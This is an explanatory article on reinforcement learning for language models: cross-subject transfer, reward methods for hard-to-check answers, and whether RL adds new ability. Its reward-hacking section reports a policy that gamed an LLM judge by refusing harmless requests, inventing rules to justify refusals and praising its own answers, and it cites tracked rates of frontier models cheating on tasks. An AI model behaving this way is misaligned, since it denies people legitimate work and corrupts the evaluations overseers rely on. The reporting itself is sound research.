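Developers can rely less on transfer if they train on many subjects. In experiments, progress in one subject has done little to undo progress in another. When Cheng and colleagues trained one model on all six GURU subjects together, it usually matched the models that were each trained on one subject, and sometimes did better.

They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on all 92,000 questions and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained from the same base model, mainly on mathematics. The table gives scores in percent. In zebra puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house, and similar facts.

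| Test | GURU | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 34.9 | 47.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.3 | 22.0 |
| Zebra puzzles | 45.2 | 0.5 |

The specialist was better at mathematics and science but almost useless at Zebra puzzles. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of subjects.

Joint training can also save computing time. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training one model on five kinds of task took 58.3% of the computing time needed to train five specialists and combine them, with similar results. The jointly trained model did slightly better at tool use than the tool-use specialist, even though none of the other four kinds of task had improved tool use on its own. The researchers suggest that practice at reasoning helps a model use tools once it has also practiced using them. But the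 jointly trained model became much worse at verifying how it reached an answer.

The variety of the training questions matters too. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on logic puzzles often improved mathematics scores but could lower programming scores, and that combining two sets of puzzles made the drop smaller. It also found that training on questions in one fixed format can make a model overfit to that format.

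### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and a small amount of RL. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs on the 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. Because everything else stays the same, such experiments can show that training on one subject caused a change in another, and they also show that transfer isn't automatic. But we can't infer from them how much transfer a far larger model would get from months of RL, especially since the studies disagree about the effect of size.

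Most of the experiments also started from Alibaba's Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues note that some surprising effects of RL, such as gains from random rewards, are much stronger in Qwen models than in others. Easy gains in mathematics after training on something else could therefore be partly specific to Qwen models.

Results from R1, a much larger model, give some support to Yin and colleagues' finding that training on checkable problems improves conversation, but training on conversation improves it much more. RL on reasoning raised R1's AlpacaEval score by about 6 points, and the last stage, which added everyday requests, raised it by about 25.

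The tasks McLaughlin cared about most are still largely untested. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use fairly short requests, and a language model judges the answers. A high score on them is weak evidence that a model can plan a company's strategy or write an important philosophy paper. As with o1, outsiders also have difficulty measuring transfer in the strongest models, because developers rarely publish which subjects they train on. A developer could measure it by leaving a subject out of RL, but the model would probably be worse at that subject.

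## Can answers be rewarded when no program can check them?

Reasoning learned on mathematics and code carries over only partly to law, medicine and open-ended conversation, so developers have also tried to reward answers in those subjects directly. This has clearly worked for questions with a short known answer, even when a fixed rule cannot recognize every correct wording. For essays, advice and other work without a known answer, the reward has to come from a model's judgment, and a policy trained against such a judge for long enough often learns to exploit it.

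### The gap between generating and verifying

Some tasks suit RL better than others because they have what Brown called, in his interview with Sequoia Capital, a "generator verifier gap". He gave solving a Sudoku puzzle as an example of a task with this gap and naming the capital of Bhutan as one without it.

The size of the gap also depends on what information the checker has. Anyone with an atlas can quickly grade an answer to a question about Bhutan's geography. A diagnosis is hard to check from a patient's notes but easy once the biopsy results are back. Methods for rewarding answers outside mathematics and code differ mainly in what they give the checker, which may be a reference answer, a list of criteria or only the question. A checker given less information has to rely more on its own ability.

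### Short answers and a small verifier

The most direct approach is to collect questions from many subjects that already have short, known answers. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, started with about 5 million items from question-and-answer forums and educational websites, and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They went back to the original web pages and kept only questions with an answer written by a person.
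2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, picked out about a million questions with a short answer that a checker could verify.
3. They removed mathematics questions below university level, because mathematics was overrepresented.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash tried each question eight times. They dropped questions that it always got wrong, since many of these were probably faulty, and questions that it always got right.

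This left about 230,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance, the humanities and other subjects. Fixed rules grade many of them badly. For a question about the work done in pushing a box, the reference answer is 4.9 J, but a rule-based program rejected "4.9 N·m", which is the same amount in a different unit.

Ma and colleagues therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on Gemini's verdicts. Given the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, it generates brief reasoning and then outputs whether the two answers match. Out of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the rule-based program accepted 22.2% and the verifier 78.7%. Because this comparison includes only answers that Gemini accepted, it does not show how often the verifier accepts wrong ones.

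RL on these questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.7% to 58.9%. A copy trained only on the mathematics questions reached 56.9%, so most of that gain did not require broad training. The other subjects mattered more on SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines. Training on all the questions raised that score from 26.7% to 34.2%, while training on mathematics alone raised it to 29.8%. Within MMLU-Pro, the model improved by 17 points in chemistry but by less than 7 in law.

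Nvidia's Nemotron-CrossThink, from the same spring, converted questions from many subjects into multiple-choice or short-answer form so that simple rules could check the answers. It dropped questions whose answers were still hard to check. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, it nearly matched General-Reasoner on MMLU-Pro (57.8%) and GPQA Diamond (38.5% against 38.8%), but did worse on SuperGPQA (29.1%).

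Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but they train a somewhat different skill from deriving an answer, because a model can work backwards from the options. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that strong models scored 10 to 20 points lower on SuperGPQA questions without the options. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on multiple-choice questions averaged about 25% across several mathematics and science tests. Copies trained on the same topics, but required to produce a number or a formula, averaged 31% or more.

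Small verifiers also have trouble with complicated answers. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with different verifiers on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects. GPT-OSS-120B is a large open model from OpenAI. The table gives the average score in percent on the same tests.

| Verifier during RL | Average score |
|---|---|
| No RL | 13.3 |
| Fixed rules | 16.3 |
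| General-Reasoner's small verifier | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.8 |

The small verifier had agreed with people on 83% of 168 difficult cases and GPT-OSS-120B on 95%, yet training with the small verifier left the model worse than no training. One likely reason for the large difference in results is that RL reinforces whatever the verifier wrongly accepts, so a mistake that is rare at first can become common. On problems with mostly numerical answers, the choice of verifier made little difference, with averages between 28.7% and 30.5%.

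### The model's own probability of the answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) argues for training without a verifier, because a verifier takes up memory and the policy may learn to exploit it. If good reasoning makes the correct answer more likely, the reward can instead be the probability the policy assigns to that answer after reasoning.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, developed a version that works with longer answers. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer. The trainer then replaces the policy's answer with the reference answer, and reads off the probability that the policy gives to each token of it. The reward is:

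r = P(reference | question, reasoning) − P(reference | question)

- P is the average probability of the tokens in the reference answer.
- The first term measures this after the policy's reasoning, and the second measures it without any reasoning.
- If the difference is negative, the reward is 0.

Suppose the reference answer has three tokens, and after the reasoning the policy gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.55. If the average without reasoning is 0.30, the reward is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. Subtracting the average without reasoning keeps the policy from being rewarded for an answer that was already easy to guess.

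The averaging matters because a correct answer can begin with an unlikely word, such as a synonym of the one the policy would have used. If the first probability in the example drops from 0.05 to 0.01, the average barely changes, but the product of the three falls by a factor of five. When Yu and colleagues based the reward on the likelihood of the whole answer, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, was 33.5%, compared with 55.4% with averaging.

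They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions from General-Reasoner. With the probability reward, its average on four general tests rose from 44.9% to 56.1%. Training with fixed rules reached 54.7%, and General-Reasoner, which uses a separate verifier, reached 54.8%. The advantage over fixed rules was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 40.5% to 48.5% with the probability reward and to 44.4% with rules.

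In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) score the policy's answer rather than its reasoning. They use 16 attempts at the same question to score each answer. The score is the average probability of the reference answer after each attempt's reasoning, with more weight on attempts whose reasoning makes the answer being scored likely. For example, the reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No". Reasoning that leads to "Quantum physics is not deterministic" also makes "No" likely, so the longer answer gets a good score.

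The table shows results for two Qwen3 base models after RL on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. The scores are average percentages over four mathematics tests and two general ones. VeriFree is the method from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*.

| Reward | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| Exact match with the reference | 46.5 | 49.5 |
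| Fixed rules | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| General-Reasoner's small verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| Conditional Expectation Reward | 48.7 | 52.3 |

Exact matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently, still produced most of the improvement. The more flexible reward added about two or three points and raised training time on the smaller model from 45 hours to 67. But all six tests have definite answers, so they may understate how much a flexible reward helps with questions that people answer in full sentences.

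Wrong answers can also get partial credit. One training question asks how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The correct answer, 14, scored 0.752. The wrong answer 94 scored almost nothing, but 13 scored 0.313. That may be reasonable if the policy used the right method and miscounted by one, but a lucky guess of 13 would get the same score.

Probability rewards still require a reference answer, and they work best when it is short. An excellent essay may share few sentences with the reference essay, and most words in a long text depend little on the reasoning that came before the text. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) tries to reduce the influence of those words by giving more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between attempts. It also rejects final answers that fail written criteria. In tests on scientific writing, medicine, legal contracts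 and finance, this combination beat the methods its developers compared it with.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should do or avoid. For a question about chest pain, it might include telling the patient when to call an ambulance, asking about other symptoms and not recommending a prescription drug. A language model checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies. If these three items have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that satisfies only the first and last gets a reward of 0.7.

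*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) applied this to medicine and science. A strong language model wrote a separate rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the model trained with the best version of this method scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that gave each answer only an overall score. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the gains over such judges as consistent. It also warns that without a verifiable signal, every reward is a proxy that a policy can satisfy without reasoning any better.

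A rubric replaces one vague judgment with several narrower ones, and people can read and correct it. But someone has to know which criteria to include, and a policy can meet all of them with an answer that is bad in a way the rubric doesn't cover.

Using rubrics to narrow a judge's decisions did not prevent reward hacking in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The experiment treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality, much as Gao and colleagues had used a "gold" reward model in 2022. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each request, and a judge with 14 billion parameters used these rubrics to score answers. Before the judge was trained for this task, the rubrics raised its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 42 to 61, where 100 is perfect agreement. After training, the agreement was 88 without rubrics and 90 with them. Policies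 trained against the rubric-guided judge still eventually got high scores from it and low ones from GPT-OSS-120B.

Experts may be able to write good answers even when they cannot specify what makes an answer good. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses such answers for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behavior. This removes the need for explicit criteria, but people still have to supply the examples.

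### Reasoning models as judges

An ordinary reward model reads an answer and outputs a score. A reasoning model can first work through the answer and look for errors, so developers can use test-time compute to improve the scoring as well as the answer.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that already had extensive training. To train Qwen3-32B as a judge, they first had the small model write 16 solutions to each of a set of hard problems, and GPT-OSS-120B labeled the solutions correct or incorrect. They then trained the judge with RL on about 19,000 of these solutions, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label. Finally, they trained the small model on 3,000 mathematics problems with only the judge's scores as a reward. The judge did not see any reference answers at this stage.

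The table gives the small model's average score in percent on five mathematics competitions, depending on what supplied the reward.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| Best of three ordinary reward models | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, judging its own answers | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without training as a judge | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4 |

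The competition problems have known answers, so these gains can be measured without relying on a judge. The trained judge also did better than a rule-based verifier that used reference answers and reached 39.6% on a set of easier-to-check problems. Giving the judge reference answers made its verdicts more accurate but did not improve the small model further (43.2%).

However, the judge was much larger than the policy and had learned from an even larger model. When the researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers, its verdicts hardly improved, and the policy reached only 37.8%. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained to judge a different model's answers did slightly worse than one without that training. The method is therefore a good way to improve a weak model with the help of a strong one. A company that wants to improve its best model has no stronger judge,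 so the most relevant result for it is the 3.6-point gain when the small model judged itself without special training.

Self-judging also helped in ordinary conversation, where the small model compared pairs of its own answers. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 37.5% to 43.9%. Another language model grades that test, so the gain is weaker evidence than the mathematics results, but it is consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that a reward model works well for training on chat.

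More thinking helps a judge less when the judge lacks a fact. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied everyday questions from a Tencent search engine. In one example, an answer claims that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. A supporting document correctly gives 1949 as the year of publication, but Orwell wrote the book in 1948. A judge that only compares the answer with the document may miss the difference.

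To train a better reward model, people labeled whether each sentence of the answers was supported by the documents and, separately, whether it was true. They also explained their labels. The resulting model was still poor at finding false sentences. It scored 0.34 on a measure that combines how many false sentences it finds with how often the sentences it flags are false, where 1 is perfect. A process reward model trained without the extra labels scored 0.32. Even so, training a policy with the new reward model made its answers up to 30% more correct. A weak reward model can therefore still be useful, but this one needed a great deal of human labor.

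### Written proofs

A written proof is harder to check than a numerical answer but easier to check than an essay. There is no single correct text to compare it with, but a trained reader can follow it line by line and find any step that fails.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that such proofs are hard to verify and that progress on them required "going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards". If the same training works wherever answers are hard to verify, it would supply much of what the original argument for general reasoning lacked.

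But Olympiad proofs are fairly easy to check. They are a few pages long, the problems have known solutions, and graders follow a detailed marking scheme. Experts usually end up agreeing on whether a proof is complete, while they may never agree on a legal strategy or a philosophy paper. OpenAI also did not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of reward the model learned from. The result is good evidence that RL can work without a final answer to match, but weak evidence about whether it can work in subjects where experts disagree.

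DeepSeek did publish a method that November, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). It had four main parts:

1. Experts scored proofs that a model had written, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a mostly sound one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. DeepSeek trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict the score.
2. The verifier could predict a low score correctly but invent the errors that justified it. DeepSeek therefore trained a further check, called meta-verification, on whether the reported errors were real.
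3. The verifier's score became the reward for the model that wrote the proofs. That model also had to assess its own work, and it earned more for an accurate assessment than for claiming that a flawed proof was correct.
4. As the proofs improved, they became harder to grade. DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each difficult proof, used meta-verification to confirm the errors it found, and trained the verifier on the results. In the last rounds, these automatic labels replaced the experts.

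With a large amount of test-time compute, the model solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students.

People still had to supply the problems and the first set of scores. After that, DeepSeek could keep the verifier ahead of the policy by spending more computation on each proof, since another reading may find an error that earlier ones missed. This depends on the gap that Brown described. Rereading a business plan, for example, would not reveal whether customers will buy the product.

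### Reward hacking

Reasoning judges are harder to exploit than ordinary ones, but Liu and colleagues found that they can fail in a less obvious way. Besides the judge with rubrics, they trained ordinary judges with up to 14 billion parameters and reasoning judges with up to 8 billion, all to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's scores. They then trained small chat models with each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

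With ordinary judges, the result resembled Gao and colleagues' curves. The training judge's scores rose to nearly the maximum, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose at first and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising too, and in some runs they rose sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

The most successful policy, which started from Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to manipulate the judge. It refused harmless requests, invented rules to justify refusing, and added text that praised its own response. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers and found this pattern in all of them. They rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times to warn against this behavior, but it still gave these answers high scores.

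The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek's R1 and close to o3. An answer that refuses to write anything should lose nearly every such comparison. This casts doubt on any study that uses a language model to judge progress in open-ended writing, unless people also read a sample of the answers.

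A judge's performance on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how well it would work in training. Non-reasoning judges agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost as well as reasoning judges did, but policies trained against the two kinds of judge turned out very differently. During RL, the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers, and it can exploit the judge once it produces one kind that the judge overrates.

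The same problem had led DeepSeek to use preference rewards only briefly at the end of R1's training, although it had tried to remove obvious biases from its reward model. It had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of training answers four times, in varied order, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. DeepSeek blamed the remaining problem on systematic errors in the reward model. Using preference rewards only briefly limits the damage, but it also limits how much a model can learn from them. R1-Zero, in contrast, trained on checkable problems for about 10,400 steps and was still improving late in the run.

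Models in use today also cheat on tasks, some of them often. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so rates can differ widely even within one company.

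Gray Swan's results compare different finished models, so they do not establish that RL caused the cheating. To isolate RL's effect, a developer would have to run the same scenarios on one model before and after RL training.

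## Does the training add new ability or bring out what was already there?

AlphaGo first learned from human games and then went far beyond them. If RL does the same for language models, it should let them solve problems they couldn't solve before. But a model's score can also rise because it reliably finds solutions it used to find only occasionally. In experiments on open models, ordinary RL has mostly made occasional successes reliable. It has also made models more likely to find some solutions they almost never produced before, and longer training or a little outside help seems to make this more common.

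### Pass@k

Researchers try to tell these effects apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, the model probably solves the same problems as before, only more often.

A tester could make exactly k attempts and see whether any is correct, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

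pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct attempt. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252, so the estimate is 0.78. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 0.67 here and is too low on average.

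To see why k matters, suppose model A has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

Model B is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But if RL had turned model A into model B, the model would have lost the ability to solve two-fifths of the problems.

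### Base models with many attempts

Studies from 2023 and 2024 disagreed about whether RL raises pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 base models (7B, 14B and 32B) and Llama 3.1 8B with copies that other researchers had trained using GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Every model got the same kind of prompt, without worked examples, and made 128 to 1,024 attempts at each problem in six mathematics tests.

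The RL-trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Two stronger RL-trained models, one trained with DAPO, began nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024, but their base models overtook them too. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

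Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows percentage scores on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
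| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy but hardly changed pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Most of the decline in pass@256 came later, when the model was probably overfitting. Between steps 150 and 450, its accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the other Omni-MATH problems. Training doesn't always cause a decline, since three of the six RL algorithms in the study matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on those problems. MATH500 left little room to show new ability, because the base model already solved 96% of it within 256 attempts.

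The RL-trained models and their starting models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained copy solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

In another test, the researchers measured how well the base model could predict the trained model's answers to two AIME problems. Those answers were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical answers. This is weaker evidence because the test covers only two problems and the measure averages over all the tokens in an answer, so an answer can look ordinary even if one crucial step was very unlikely.

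Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining both makes RL possible and limits it, because a model's attempts stay close to what pretraining made likely. Attempts that differ greatly from this are usually nonsense, so they get no reward. Distillation, by contrast, trains a model on another model's solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every k.

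### Lucky guesses

When k, the number of attempts, is large, a model can also reach the right answer by accident. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked in two ways whether the base model was reaching correct answers by luck. First, they removed AIME problems that the base model occasionally got right without writing any reasoning. On the remaining 18 of 30 problems, the base model still overtook the trained one. Second, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained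 model for four of six. The programming results also suggest that luck doesn't explain the base model's correct answers, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

So guessing explains some of the base models' success but probably not most of it. A stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are valid. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) review the dispute in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and report that RL's gains often look larger on this measure. They also warn that a study can overstate RL's gains by giving the RL-trained model many attempts and the base model only one or a few.

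### Longer training and outside help

Yue and colleagues' own run lasted 450 steps, compared with about 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. A 2025 project called ProRL trained for longer on varied tasks, with a penalty for drifting from a reference model and periodic resets. According to Tu and colleagues, this training produced solutions that sampling from the base model did not, and it helped most on tasks where the base model had done poorly. They also describe a method that gives extra reward to correct attempts to which the model had assigned low probability, which improved theorem proving when the model had many attempts.

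Recent results at large k still support Yue and colleagues' main finding about ordinary RL. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, ordinary RL changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 points. A different procedure raised it by 9.8 points over the starting models:

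1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. The researchers pick ten problems that it rarely solves and ten that it just fails to solve. A stronger model writes solutions to them, and the first model briefly learns to imitate these.
3. Ordinary GRPO follows, on problems of suitable difficulty.

They did this three times, taking new measurements at the start of each round. The teacher's solutions may account for part of the gain, since distillation raises pass@k by itself. But the teacher provided only about 20 worked solutions per round, so it mainly supplied a starting point for RL to build on. The result fits the earlier evidence that ordinary RL stalls on problems a model never solves.

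Yin and colleagues found that three RL-trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base beat the base model on 90 AIME problems at every number of attempts per problem up to 32. They did not test more attempts, so this does not contradict Yue and colleagues, whose base models often needed more than 32 to catch up.

### Gains from random rewards

If RL mainly brings out existing ability, the reward might not need to be very informative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, replacing the correct reward with increasingly poor ones. The model's accuracy on MATH500 was 49.4% before training.

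| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they gave the Qwen model almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, random rewards generally brought no improvement or made results worse. Even for the Qwen model, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which was too recent to be in its pretraining text. The other rewards changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

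Researchers have offered several compatible explanations, one of which concerns the algorithm. Random rewards make each answer more likely as often as less likely, so on average they should have no effect. But GRPO's clipping restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so random rewards tend to reinforce what the model already does often. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, and runs got better or worse by chance. They first presented the clipping explanation as a hypothesis, then made it their main explanation in a February 2026 revision. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

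Training that strengthens a model's existing habit helps only if the habit is good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it did not. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points without training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by about 22 points. With correct rewards, the use of code rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that it was also learning something new.

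Memorization is another explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems on a test from May 2025, after its release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces how training with poor rewards can switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

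Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized. Random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Correct rewards steadily improved it beyond the base model's performance ceiling. This is some of the better evidence that RL can add ability, although long arithmetic is a narrow skill.

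Some of the measured gain also came from baseline scores that were too low. Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the standard chat format, which they did not see in pretraining, so RL can raise the score just by adapting them to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if RL improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model's score with ordinary worked examples in its prompt.

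These findings cast doubt on results from a single model family. Many studies had tested new kinds of reward only on Qwen models. When Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods on other families, the methods usually brought no gain. A new reward that helps a Qwen model may be no more informative than a random one, so researchers need to compare it with random rewards or test it on other models. The same doubt applies to the dispute over pass@k, because Yue and colleagues used mostly Qwen models and only one Llama model in mathematics.

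### Backtracking in base models

Base models already backtrack occasionally, so the backtracking that surprised o1's researchers did not come entirely from RL. Yue and colleagues print one example, selected by hand from 2,048 attempts that Qwen2.5-7B made before any RL. The AIME problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model first got −88/3, wrote that the number of residents cannot be negative, and started again. It then reached the false equation 900 = 1,924, wrote "Let's try a different approach" and got the correct answer, 73.

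The answer also shows how hard it is to judge such reasoning. In its last calculation, the model used 1,924 for a total that should be 2,024 and subtracted 805 instead of 905, so the two mistakes cancel out. The base model noticed that its results were impossible and tried again, but not reliably enough to find its actual errors.

RL can even make some of this behavior rarer. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, studied words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Pretrained models often give these words a low probability. When an attempt fails, GRPO penalizes every word in it, and over time the model stops using these words except where they were already probable.

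This can be true even though "wait" became much more common in R1-Zero's answers, because a model may write the word more often overall while trying fewer unexpected departures. When Huang and colleagues protected such words from the penalty, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.2% on five mathematics tests, 2.7 points more than with earlier methods. Part of RL's apparent limit may therefore come from algorithms that discard useful options too early.

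### What RL changes in a chess model

In ordinary text, nobody can list every possible next step and its probability. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by using chess, where each position has few legal moves and a program can check which is best. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games written as text, then trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, as a kind of chain of thought. Finally, they ran GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

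RL steadily raised pass@1. In all but the smallest of the models compared, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and more pretraining often raised it more than RL did with the same amount of computation. This matches the results in mathematics.

The researchers then looked at individual moves. If RL only sharpened the model's existing preferences, the new policy would be a power of the old one:

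πnew(a | s) ∝ πold(a | s)^α

- s is the position on the board, and a is a legal move.
- πold and πnew are the policies before and after RL.
- α is a number greater than 1. The larger it is, the more the policy favors moves that were already likely.
- ∝ means "is proportional to": the values still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

With α = 2, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. This kind of sharpening never changes the order of the moves, so it cannot make an unlikely move the most likely one. In a detailed analysis of a 50-million-parameter model, the best single value of α was 1.35, which closed only 17% of the gap between the old policy and the new one.

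The effect of RL depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred. These effects partly offset each other, and Shen and colleagues say this is why pass@k barely improved.

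A model that gives a move a probability just below 5% would still play it at least once in 16 attempts more than half the time. So the study shows that RL can overturn a model's preferences, but not that it finds moves the model would almost never have made. The models also learned to consider more alternatives at each point but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with long continuations.

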